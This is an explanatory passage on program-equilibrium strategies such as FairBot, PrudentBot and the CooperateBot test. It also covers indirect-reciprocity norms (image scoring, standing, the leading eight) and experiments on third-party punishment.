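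The behavioural distance between two programs is the number of opponents in the library against which the two act differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the code's length. The two distances can be compared using the transparency level $t$, which is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to 3 bits of uncertainty, so a signal with $t = 0.5$ removes 1.5 bits on average.

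As with their version of DUPOC, a program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least $\alpha$, the *caution threshold*. At $t = 0$ every program in the library has probability 1/8, as if the opponent had refused to reveal anything. DUPOC would cooperate with three of the eight, so its total is 37.5%. If $\alpha$ is 37.5% or lower, DUPOC cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot. Otherwise it defects against every opponent, including its own copy. No choice of $\alpha$ avoids both misses and false alarms until the signal carries some information.

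For each $\alpha$ from 0.5 upwards, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears at a certain level of transparency and remains at every higher level:

| Caution threshold $\alpha$ | Transparency needed, behavioural signal | Transparency needed, syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

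More cautious programs need more information, and programs that insist on certainty need to identify the opponent exactly. The syntactic signal supports cooperation with less information than the behavioural signal when caution is low, but the reverse is true at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At or above the levels in the table, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural signal. In these ranges, such as a transparency between 0.34 and 0.37 at $\alpha = 0.9$, the mix of programs kept cycling, and both sides cooperated in only about a fifth of matches.

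The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that DUPOC finds no short proof that another program's search fails, which is an open question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with none in between. The experimenters also set the transparency level for everyone, so the players could not choose how much to reveal. The experiments therefore indicate how much disclosure is enough for these eight programs, but they do not test a trigger that punishes refusal.

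### When a narrower request is enough

A refusal is good evidence of hostility if a willing cooperator would have had no reason to refuse. The cooperator must lose less by showing its code than it gains from cooperation, which is 2 here, and the reader must know that the other side is able to show its code. The reader must also be able to analyse the code, or the cooperator gains nothing by revealing it. The code must contain nothing that the reader could use against its owner, unless the reader's program is committed not to do so. The more of these conditions fail, the more likely it is that a program that shows no code is a willing cooperator.

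In that case a program could accept less than the full code. Under the theorem on undetectable deviations, such a request fails if the author could swap in a defector without changing the answer. Asking for results on a fixed set of test inputs fails if the program can recognise a real match, because the author can make it defect only on inputs outside that set. Asking a trusted mediator to compare the code can work even if the mediator reports only a single bit. Asking for the code with its passwords and prices removed can also work, as long as the rest determines the action.

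Cryptography may allow still narrower answers. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how someone can commit to a hidden set of rules and then run it so that the players find out if the rules were not followed. A program could perhaps use a similar method to prove that it will cooperate if the other program does, without showing how it decides. The proof would have to include that condition, because an unconditional promise to cooperate invites the other side to defect. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

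The reader should decide what counts as an answer, because a player who chooses what to reveal can use that choice to its own advantage. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A judges each move by the worst outcome it could lead to. There is a move A would otherwise avoid, but player B truthfully commits to one of the outcomes that could follow it. A then makes that move, and B gets 3 instead of 2. But a partial answer is not suspicious in itself. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a sender can do as well as possible by proving only which of several groups the truth belongs to.

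Refusing a narrow request is stronger evidence than refusing to show the full code, because it has fewer harmless explanations. A player willing to cooperate, but whose payoff would fall by 3 if it showed its full code, would reveal nothing to an opponent who insisted on seeing all of it. The same player would answer a narrower question that lowered its payoff by 0.5. In a one-shot game, though, a program cannot request the full code first and settle for less after a refusal. Its author has to write the narrower request into the program from the start, and the other author can read it before deciding what to reveal.

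## Code that defects against third parties

A program's code reveals how it would treat every opponent, not only the one reading it, so a trigger can depend on how the program would treat a third party. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot exploits it by defecting.

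The announcement of a 2013 tournament for programs that read each other's code included a sample entry with nearly the opposite rule. It runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates only if the opponent cooperates in that game. This *CooperateBot test* punishes programs that exploit CooperateBot, such as PrudentBot.

Barasz and colleagues describe two more programs of this kind, mainly as counterexamples. *JustBot* cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with FairBot, and *TrollBot* cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. To compare the four, we can suppose that the CooperateBot test also searches for a proof instead of running its opponent.

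| Program | What the opponent must provably do | Which it cooperates with, out of FairBot, PrudentBot, the CooperateBot test, CooperateBot and DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperate with PrudentBot and defect against DefectBot | FairBot, PrudentBot |
| **CooperateBot test** | Cooperate with CooperateBot | FairBot, the CooperateBot test, CooperateBot |
| **JustBot** | Cooperate with FairBot | All except DefectBot |
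| **TrollBot** | Cooperate with DefectBot | CooperateBot |

### PrudentBot's two proofs

PrudentBot looks for its two proofs in different systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
   and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Like FairBot, PrudentBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. To cooperate with FairBot, it must also prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means showing that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, so it could prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove but PA+1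 has as an axiom.

PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots:

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. So PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.
3. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

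Two PrudentBots also cooperate, but only because they search for the proof of cooperation in PA, the weaker of the two systems they use. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can prove that this search fails. If PrudentBot used PA+1 for both searches, proving that this search fails would require PA+2. Neither copy could then verify that the other defects against DefectBot, so both would defect.

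PrudentBots with different proof systems can fail to cooperate for the same reason. In the online discussion of Barasz and colleagues' paper, a coauthor gave the exact condition for cooperation. The system each program uses for its proof about DefectBot must be able to prove the consistency of the system in which the other program searches for a proof of cooperation. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore needlessly fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. The coauthor recommended keeping PA for the proof of cooperation and using PA+$N$, with a large $N$, for the proof about DefectBot. A version with PA and PA+100 cooperates with the original PrudentBot, and even with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

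### Why PrudentBot consults a third party

PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot as an indirect test of whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. The philosopher Peter Danielson based a strategy on asking that question directly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this strategy reciprocal cooperation. A player who follows it cooperates if the other player would match whichever move it made, and otherwise defects. Such a player exploits CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

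Barasz and colleagues prove that *modal agents* must consult a third party to both exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot, even though reciprocal cooperation involves no third party and so looks simpler than PrudentBot's rule. A modal agent's action depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts, either towards the agent itself or towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it reacts to its opponent's text.

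Suppose that $X$ is a modal agent that consults no third party, and that $X$ and FairBot cooperate with each other.

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that $X$ cooperates with it, so PA must prove this.
2. PA can also verify that this proof exists, and so it proves that FairBot cooperates with $X$.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with $X$ too.
4. What PA can prove about the opponent's action towards $X$ is all that $X$ has to go on, and it is the same for FairBot and CooperateBot. So $X$ also cooperates with CooperateBot.

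In the discussion of the paper, a reader proposed a program close to Danielson's rule. The program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cannot prove "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". Another reader replied that, by the theorem, FairBot defects against it. The first reader thought FairBot was to blame. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot could prove anything and would cooperate with everyone, so the right response would be to defect. FairBot cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent, so it cannot prove that the proposed program will cooperate.

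Oesterheld and Filan thought of a similar program in conversation and at first expected it to work, but Oesterheld then saw a difficulty. The program cooperates only if it finds no proof that it can safely defect, and its copy may be unable to prove that this search fails. PrudentBot avoids this problem because it cooperates when both of its searches succeed. PA can confirm that PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot can use this fact in its proof.

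LaVictoire, one of the paper's authors, recalls in a forum post that an agent he and his coauthors designed before PrudentBot did almost everything they wanted but did not cooperate with FairBot. They found PrudentBot only after two of them had written software that computes the outcome between any two reasonably simple modal agents.

Oesterheld told Filan that he finds PrudentBot's check hacky, because how an opponent treats DefectBot is a different matter from how it would respond to a defection by PrudentBot. The check can go wrong in two ways:

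- An author could add a line to CooperateBot so that it defects if the opponent's text is DefectBot's. The new program still cooperates with PrudentBot whatever PrudentBot does, but it passes the check. PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2 when it could have had 3, and the other author gets 2 instead of −1.
- An author could add a line to FairBot so that it cooperates with DefectBot, perhaps out of charity. This program would return PrudentBot's cooperation, but it fails the check, so PrudentBot defects. The other program then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates and defects too.

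A program could instead defect against any opponent that never reads its opponent's code. Oesterheld thinks such checks are worth adding to win a tournament but finds them unsatisfying. A programmer could evade this check by writing a program that reads its opponent's code and ignores it.

### How the tests treat each other

The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot test | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
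|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **CooperateBot test** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

PrudentBot and the CooperateBot test each cooperate with FairBot and with their own copies, but they defect against each other:

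1. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.
2. The CooperateBot test therefore defects against PrudentBot.
3. PrudentBot cannot prove that the CooperateBot test cooperates with it, because it doesn't, so PrudentBot defects as well.

This conflict is needless. The CooperateBot test defects against DefectBot, as PrudentBot requires, so PrudentBot would cooperate with the test if it could prove that the test would cooperate in return. PrudentBot correctly predicts that the test will defect, so only the test raises a false alarm. The test is right that PrudentBot would exploit CooperateBot, but it may be wrong to treat this as a sign of how PrudentBot would act towards a program that can respond.

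PrudentBot scores 1 more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 less against each CooperateBot test. Among these five programs, PrudentBot is therefore the better choice of the two only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as CooperateBot tests. If a program is equally likely to meet any of the five, FairBot averages 1.6, PrudentBot 1.4 and the CooperateBot test 1.2.

### How to exploit the CooperateBot test

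The CooperateBot test has a more serious weakness than its conflict with PrudentBot. It never checks how the opponent treats the CooperateBot test itself, so a program can pass by cooperating with CooperateBot alone:

```
if opponent_code == cooperatebot_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Code that uses the CooperateBot test cooperates with this program and gets −1, while the program gets 3. The sample entry was especially easy to exploit because it tested opponents against one particular version of CooperateBot, whose text anyone could copy from the announcement.

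This crude exploiter does badly against other programs, getting 0 from FairBot and PrudentBot and only 2 from CooperateBot, which it could have exploited. A better exploiter would be FairBot with an extra line that makes it defect if the opponent's text matches that of the CooperateBot test. It would still cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot, but would get 3 instead of 2 from the CooperateBot test. So two CooperateBot tests are not a program equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching to an exploiter. Two PrudentBots are an equilibrium, for the same reason that two DUPOCs are.

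Adding PrudentBot's other requirement makes the CooperateBot test unexploitable. The revised program cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates both with it and with CooperateBot. Two copies of the program cooperate, by Löb's theorem, and PA is strong enough for both proofs because neither requires showing that a search fails. The exploiters above would now get 0. But the revised program still defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot.

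### Is it wrong to exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw in FairBot that it cooperates with CooperateBot. They anticipate the objection that a program should cooperate with programs that trust it blindly, and reply that it is too tempting to think of such programs as people. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, and would rather stay at home than infect their friends. The virus could have mutated and made this person so ill that they had to go to hospital, where it might have started a full outbreak. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

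The authors admit that the example is facetious, but their point is serious. Things in the world don't come labelled as agents or non-agents, and almost anything that doesn't react to predictions of one's behaviour can count as a CooperateBot in some game. LaVictoire makes the same point by saying that a program should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

But the virus has no author, while a CooperateBot in a program game has one, who gets −1. Barasz and colleagues note that if one cared enough about the virus, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same is true of caring about the other author. If a player adds the other player's payoff to its own with weight $w$, cooperating changes its total by

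$$3w - 1$$

whatever the other player does. When $w$ is above one third, the player does best to cooperate with CooperateBot, but also with DefectBot. So equal concern for every author's payoff cannot justify sparing CooperateBot while punishing DefectBot. That would take a further principle, for instance that people who cooperate deserve more consideration than people who don't.

A selfish player may also have a reason to spare CooperateBot, because other programs can check how it treats CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that he would not want to cooperate with a rock that happened to have "cooperate" written on it. But if someone who knew the research on program games had submitted a CooperateBot, he would suspect that other programs were simulating his program's response to it. Most tournament entrants are less sophisticated. Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of entries don't work,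 and he thought one should mostly try to exploit such programs in a tournament.

Filan considered a program that would check whether its opponent was written by a strategist, and exploit it only if it wasn't. He worried that programmers would write this check in different ways and that some would get it wrong. The check would also make the program more complicated, and so harder for others to prove things about.

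A reader of LaVictoire's post showed how much a program can lose by exploiting CooperateBot, using the same list of programs that Oesterheld described to Filan. Level 0 is CooperateBot, level 1 is the CooperateBot test as it appeared in the tournament announcement, and each further level tests its opponent against the level below. FairBot gets 2 from every level. PrudentBot gets 3 from level 0 and nothing from the rest. Because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot therefore defects against level 1. That defection makes level 2 defect, and the same pattern repeats at each higher level.

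So PrudentBot does better than FairBot against this series only if level 0 is more than twice as common as all the higher levels together. One of the paper's authors answered that he was content to defect against every level unless he expected the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought of as occurring naturally. Other readers suggested defecting against level 0 only. That strategy earns 3 from level 0, −1 from level 1 and 2 from every higher level, so it beats FairBot if level 0 is more than three times as common as level 1.

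Programs might protect others besides CooperateBot. Another reader imagined a MamaBear, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with its BabyBear, and a BabyBear can be any program. The reader noted that the number of MamaBears for each BabyBear is an empirical question. Nobody protects cold viruses in this way, so the paper's cold virus example leaves out the main selfish reason to spare CooperateBot, which is that other programs might defect against those that exploit it.

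One reader argues, however, that exploiting CooperateBot also benefits others by holding back the programs on which defectors depend. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots earn 2 like everyone else, so they can spread. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can survive by exploiting them. PrudentBots prevent this at first because a CooperateBot earns −1 against each of them. The protection may not last, because FairBots do as well as PrudentBots in a population of PrudentBots and can gradually replace them. CooperateBots can then spread.

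### No program does best against every opponent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and worse against the CooperateBot test. One might hope for a program that does at least as well as any other against every opponent, but Barasz and colleagues show that there is none. For any program $X$, someone could write:

```
if opponent_code == X_code:
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

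$X$ gets at most 0 against this program, while a program with any other text can get 3 by defecting. One could also write a program that cooperates only with $X$. If every opponent did this, $X$ would get at least 2 from each, however badly designed it was, and all other programs would get at most 0.

These opponents seem unfair because they react to $X$'s text rather than its behavior. Filan compared them to a problem in decision theory, where one can make any theory of rational choice look bad by imagining someone who punches whoever follows it. Oesterheld replied that most people would agree that a fair problem should depend on how someone behaves, not on which theory they follow, though he doubted this condition was enough.

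A program can punish an opponent for how it treats third parties. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent $W$, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. It can do this by testing how its opponent treats $W$. The CooperateBot test uses CooperateBot as $W$, so it cooperates with FairBot and punishes PrudentBot for exploiting CooperateBot. A program that cooperated only with opponents that provably defect against CooperateBot would do the reverse, punishing FairBot for not exploiting CooperateBot.

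*UnfairBot*, which a reader proposed in the discussion of Barasz and colleagues' paper, rewards defection against itself. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it:

1. Suppose PA were inconsistent. Then it would prove everything, all of a modal agent's searches would succeed, and the agent would take the same action against every opponent. PA can prove that this would follow.
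2. To get both programs to cooperate, PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot.
3. These are different actions, so together with step 1 they would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which is impossible.

A program that reads text can avoid this difficulty by recognising both programs, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against UnfairBot. PA can prove that it will do so, and the program gets 2 from FairBot and 3 from UnfairBot.

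JustBot poses another problem for modal agents. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always take the same action. Modal agents respond only to behaviour and must treat the two alike, but the best responses to them differ. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, while JustBot never checks how its opponent treats JustBot. A simple program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everyone else, which earns it 2 against FairBot and 3 against JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because it would have to treat JustBot differently from FairBot.

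Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot is still good enough against the modal agents it is likely to meet. They don't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally but have no formal way to exclude them. A reader suggested ignoring programs that would die out in a population where higher payoffs lead to more copies, and expected TrollBot to be one of them. TrollBot gets nothing from FairBot or PrudentBot but gets 3 from the CooperateBot test, so whether it dies out depends on which programs it meets. The CooperateBot test might survive too, since it does as well as FairBot against every program in the table except PrudentBot. The CooperateBot test was also the sample entry in a real tournament, so it isn't a contrived counterexample.

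## Excusing defection against defectors

A trigger that responds to defection against third parties needs an exception for retaliation. Without one, a program would punish FairBot for defecting against DefectBot, which FairBot does to protect itself. PrudentBot even requires its opponents to defect against DefectBot. But if a program excuses some defections, its author has to decide which ones to excuse and how to treat a program that punishes an excused defector.

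Biologists and economists know this problem from the theory of *indirect reciprocity*, in which people decide whether to help someone based on how that person has treated others. The theory deals with past acts rather than code, but it covers in detail what happens when a rule doesn't excuse retaliation.

### How image scoring spreads a conflict

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population whose members meet in random pairs, each made up of a *donor* and a *recipient*. The donor can give up $c$ to provide the recipient with a larger benefit $b$. (The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far amounts to two such decisions, one by each player, with $c = 1$ and $b = 3$.) Every player has an *image score* that everyone else knows. It starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player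 refuses, whoever the recipient is. A strategy is a threshold, and a donor helps if the recipient's score is at least that high.

In one simulation, 100 players averaged 2.5 interactions each before leaving offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, everyone had a threshold of 0, the strictest threshold that still helps a newcomer. Cooperation did not last when the simulation included rare mutations. Unconditional helpers gradually replaced the players who discriminated, defectors then exploited the helpers, and discriminators eventually drove out the defectors. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation requires the probability of knowing a recipient's score to exceed $c/b$, which is one third with the payoffs used here.

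The score is flawed because it falls after every refusal. Suppose D has refused to help a cooperator and has a score of −1, while A, C and E each have a score and a threshold of 0.

1. A meets D and refuses to help, so A's score falls to −1.
2. C meets A, sees a negative score and refuses. C's score falls to −1.
3. E meets C and refuses for the same reason, and E's score falls too.

Only D refused to help a player with an acceptable score, yet four players now have bad scores. Each refusal raises the donor's payoff by 1 and lowers the recipient's by 3, compared with helping. A player who has already helped someone has a score of 1 and can refuse one defector without falling below the threshold, but not two.

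Mistakes make this much worse. Take a simpler version in which only a player's last act counts, and suppose that everyone tries to help recipients with a good image and refuses the rest. An intended act of help fails with probability $e$. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses and becomes bad, and a donor who meets a good one becomes bad only by mistake. If each player acts as donor once per round, the share $x$ of players with a bad image changes to

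$$x_{\text{new}} = x + e(1 - x)$$

Under image scoring, the share of the population with a bad image never falls. With an error rate of 1%, it reaches half after 69 rounds, and eventually nobody helps anyone. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once there are errors.

Leimar and Hammerstein also objected in 2001 that a selfish player has no reason to follow the rule. When C refuses A, C saves 1 but gets a worse score, and may lose a benefit of 3 later as a result. If the chance of that loss is above one third, C does better by helping A and would also do better by helping D, so the rule gives C a reason to stop punishing.

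### How standing stops it

The economist Robert Sugden described a remedy in 1986. Everyone starts in good *standing*. A player loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing and regains it by helping. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't affect a player's own standing.

| Refusal | Donor's reputation under image scoring | Donor's reputation under standing |
|---|---|---|
| **D refuses a cooperator** | Bad | Bad |
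| **A refuses D** | Bad | Good |
| **C refuses A** | Bad | Bad |
| **E refuses C** | Bad | Good |

Under the standing rule, A's refusal is justified, so C should help A, and no further refusals follow. If C refuses A anyway, C loses its good standing. E may then refuse C, and the next player should still help E. Players may refuse only D and C, because only those two refused players in good standing.

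In the simplified model, a donor who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation now keeps a good one, so only mistakes create new bad reputations. If the error rate is $e$, the share of players with bad reputations settles at $e/(1+e)$. At an error rate of 1%, that share is about 1%, and donors help in about 98% of meetings. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative strategy can spread.

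Excusing a refusal requires more information than updating an image score, for which an observer needs to see only what the donor did. To judge E's refusal, the observer must also know whether C was in bad standing, which depends on A's standing, which in turn depends on D's. A public record with one entry per player would be enough, but someone has to keep it and everyone has to trust it.

### What the leading eight have in common

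In 2004 Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that work. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) divides such a rule, or social norm, into an *assessment rule*, which assigns the donor a reputation after each act, and an *action rule*, which determines whether the donor helps. If reputations are either good or bad, the assessment rule has to cover eight cases, because the donor may be good or bad, may help or refuse, and may face a good or bad recipient. That allows 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. The action rule depends on both players' reputations, so it covers four cases and allows 2⁴ = 16 rules. Together they make 4,096 possible combinations.

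Eight of these, now called the *leading eight*, are stable and lead to cooperation even when the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost. They agree on three principles:

- Helping a good recipient makes the donor good, whatever its reputation was before.
- Refusing a good recipient makes the donor bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

The first principle lets a defector recover its reputation, and the second makes the rule provocable. The third, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls justified punishment, excuses defection against a defector. Image scoring satisfies the first two but not the third.

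These principles settle five of the eight cases. The leading eight differ in the other three, which are a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing one. Each of the three can be judged good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. *Simple standing* is the most lenient of the eight and treats the donor as good in all three cases. *Stern judging* is stricter. Under it, a donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad, just like one who refuses a good recipient.

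### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public. As *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains, this is as if a central authority judged every act and the whole population adopted its verdict. Observers who make their own judgements may disagree about a donor because one of them missed or misinterpreted an act that another saw. That disagreement affects how they judge everyone who later deals with the donor.

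Suppose P has mistakenly concluded that A is bad, while Q still considers A good. P refuses to help A and believes the refusal is justified. Q sees P refuse a good player, so Q considers P bad and refuses to help P. Anyone who shares P's opinion of A then considers Q bad for refusing P. The chain of refusals that standing was meant to stop has started again, even though every player is following the same rule.

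With stern judging, disagreements also spread when players help. If C helps A, Q approves and P disapproves, and if C refuses, it is the other way round. Either way, they now disagree about C as well. Let $a$ be the probability that two observers agree about a recipient, and suppose each independently misperceives the donor's act with probability $e$. The probability that they agree about the donor is then

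$$a_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)^2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the two observers begin in full agreement and the error rate $e$ is 5%, they agree in 90.5% of cases after the first round, 83% after the second and 56% after the tenth. With any error rate above zero, agreement eventually falls to 50%, the same as if both observers tossed coins.

More lenient rules can recover from P's mistake. Under simple standing, both observers approve if C helps A, whatever they think of A, and P corrects the mistake the next time P sees A help someone. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares how fast the leading eight recover from a single disagreement, and finds that the key factor is how they judge a good player who helps a bad one.

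*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight with private judgements. When observers sometimes misperceived an act, most of the eight were no longer stable. Even if one of them evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably. Hilbe and colleagues concluded that stable moral systems depend on reliable information and on keeping people's opinions of each other in agreement.

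More recent results clarify the public case but do not remove this difficulty. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) fully describe the stable norms when assessment is public. Their description reproduces the leading eight and also covers several types of error and a third action, in which the donor gives up some payoff to punish the recipient. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) studies private assessment and distinguishes perception errors, in which the observer misreads what the donor did, from assessment errors, in which the observer sees the act correctly but assigns the wrong reputation. When nearly everyone has a good reputation, the two kinds of error have similar effects, because reputations depend mostly on the observed act.

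### Whether people grant the excuse

Economists have measured how people treat defectors who did them no harm. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), had pairs of students in Zurich play a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player had 10 points and could keep them or transfer them to the other player. The experimenters tripled any points transferred. An outsider could spend points to punish either player, who lost 3 points for each one spent. The outsider gained nothing by punishing, and had to choose a punishment for every combination of moves before learning what the players had done, much as a programmer decides in advance how a program will respond.

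Of the 24 outsiders, 46% punished a player who had defected against a cooperator, and average spending across all 24 was 3.35 points. When both players had defected, only 21% punished them, and average spending was 0.58 points per defector. So outsiders largely excused defection against a defector. The players had moved simultaneously, however, so neither could have known about the other's defection or been responding to it.

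In another experiment, 94 students could punish either their own opponent or a member of a different pair. Students who had faced a defector spent 8.4 points on punishing them. Outsiders spent 3.1 points on punishing a defector whose opponent had cooperated, and 1.4 when both players had defected. They spent about the same on punishing a player who had cooperated with a defector (0.7) as one who had cooperated with a cooperator (0.6), so there was no sign of stern judging's rule against helping bad players.

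*Second vs. Third Party Punishment under Costly Monitoring* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014) extended this design to 134 students in Heidelberg. Students had to pay a fee of 0, 5 or 10 tokens to make their punishment depend on whether the other person had cooperated. Those who didn't pay could still punish, but they had to treat cooperators and defectors alike. The table shows average spending on punishment, excluding the fee. The figures for outsiders cover only cases in which the punished player's opponent had cooperated.

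| | Opponent punishes defector | Opponent punishes cooperator | Outsider punishes defector | Outsider punishes cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fehr and Fischbacher** | 8.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| **Goeschl and Jarke, no fee** | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| **Goeschl and Jarke, fee of 5** | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| **Goeschl and Jarke, fee of 10** | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

A player gained 10 by defecting and lost 3 for each token someone spent on punishment, so punishment made defection unprofitable only if people spent at least 3⅓ tokens more on defectors than on cooperators. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, opponents spent that much more, but a single outsider did not. Outsiders in Goeschl and Jarke's experiment also spent enough when there was no fee, although only 22 students took part in that condition. Neither group spent enough under either fee.

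The fee reduced punishment, but some students still punished without finding out what the other person had done, and outsiders did this more often than opponents. Goeschl and Jarke conclude that the two groups are more alike than different and that outsiders are no more careful than opponents. An earlier version, *Non-Strategic Punishment when Monitoring is Costly* (2013), emphasized the differences and found that as the fee rose, incentives weakened more when outsiders punished than when opponents did. In both versions, the fee bought information only about what the punished player had done. To check an excuse, an observer also has to find out about the victim, which can add another fee.

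### What the code adds

A's refusal to help D doesn't show whether A follows the standing rule or never helps anyone, since either kind of player would refuse. An observer who sees only A's actions has to wait until A meets a cooperator to find out, but a program that can read A's code can check immediately how A would treat one. It can also establish why A defects against D, for instance because A has found no proof that D will cooperate, or because D's text differs from A's.

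Reading code also brings programs closer to public assessment, since they all judge from the same text. But their limits on time and proof length may differ. Suppose D's defection takes a long search to prove. A program with a large limit finds the proof and excuses A for defecting against D. A program with a small limit may be able to prove only that A defects, so it condemns A. The two disagree about A, as P and Q did, although neither has made a mistake.

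Programs also lack the order of events that standing relies on. D had already refused a cooperator when A refused D, so an observer could tell who started. In a one-shot program game, both defections happen at once. A rule could instead excuse a program's defection whenever the victim would defect against it too. This excuses FairBot for defecting against DefectBot, but it also excuses DefectBot for defecting against FairBot. No program could commit an inexcusable defection against an unexploitable one, which by definition never cooperates while its opponent defects. Under this rule, exploiting a cooperator is still inexcusable, but an observer cannot tell which side is responsible for a needless conflict.

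### Excuses that depend on other excuses

One way to tell the two sides apart is to copy the standing rule and call a program bad if it defects against any good program, and good otherwise. This works for CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. CooperateBot never defects, so it is good. DefectBot defects against CooperateBot, so it is bad. FairBot defects only against DefectBot, so it is good.

The rule has no consistent answer when CUPOD, with a large proof limit, replaces FairBot. CUPOD defects against DefectBot, which is excusable, and against its own copy. If CUPOD is good, it defects against a good program and must be bad. If it is bad, it defects only against bad programs and must be good.

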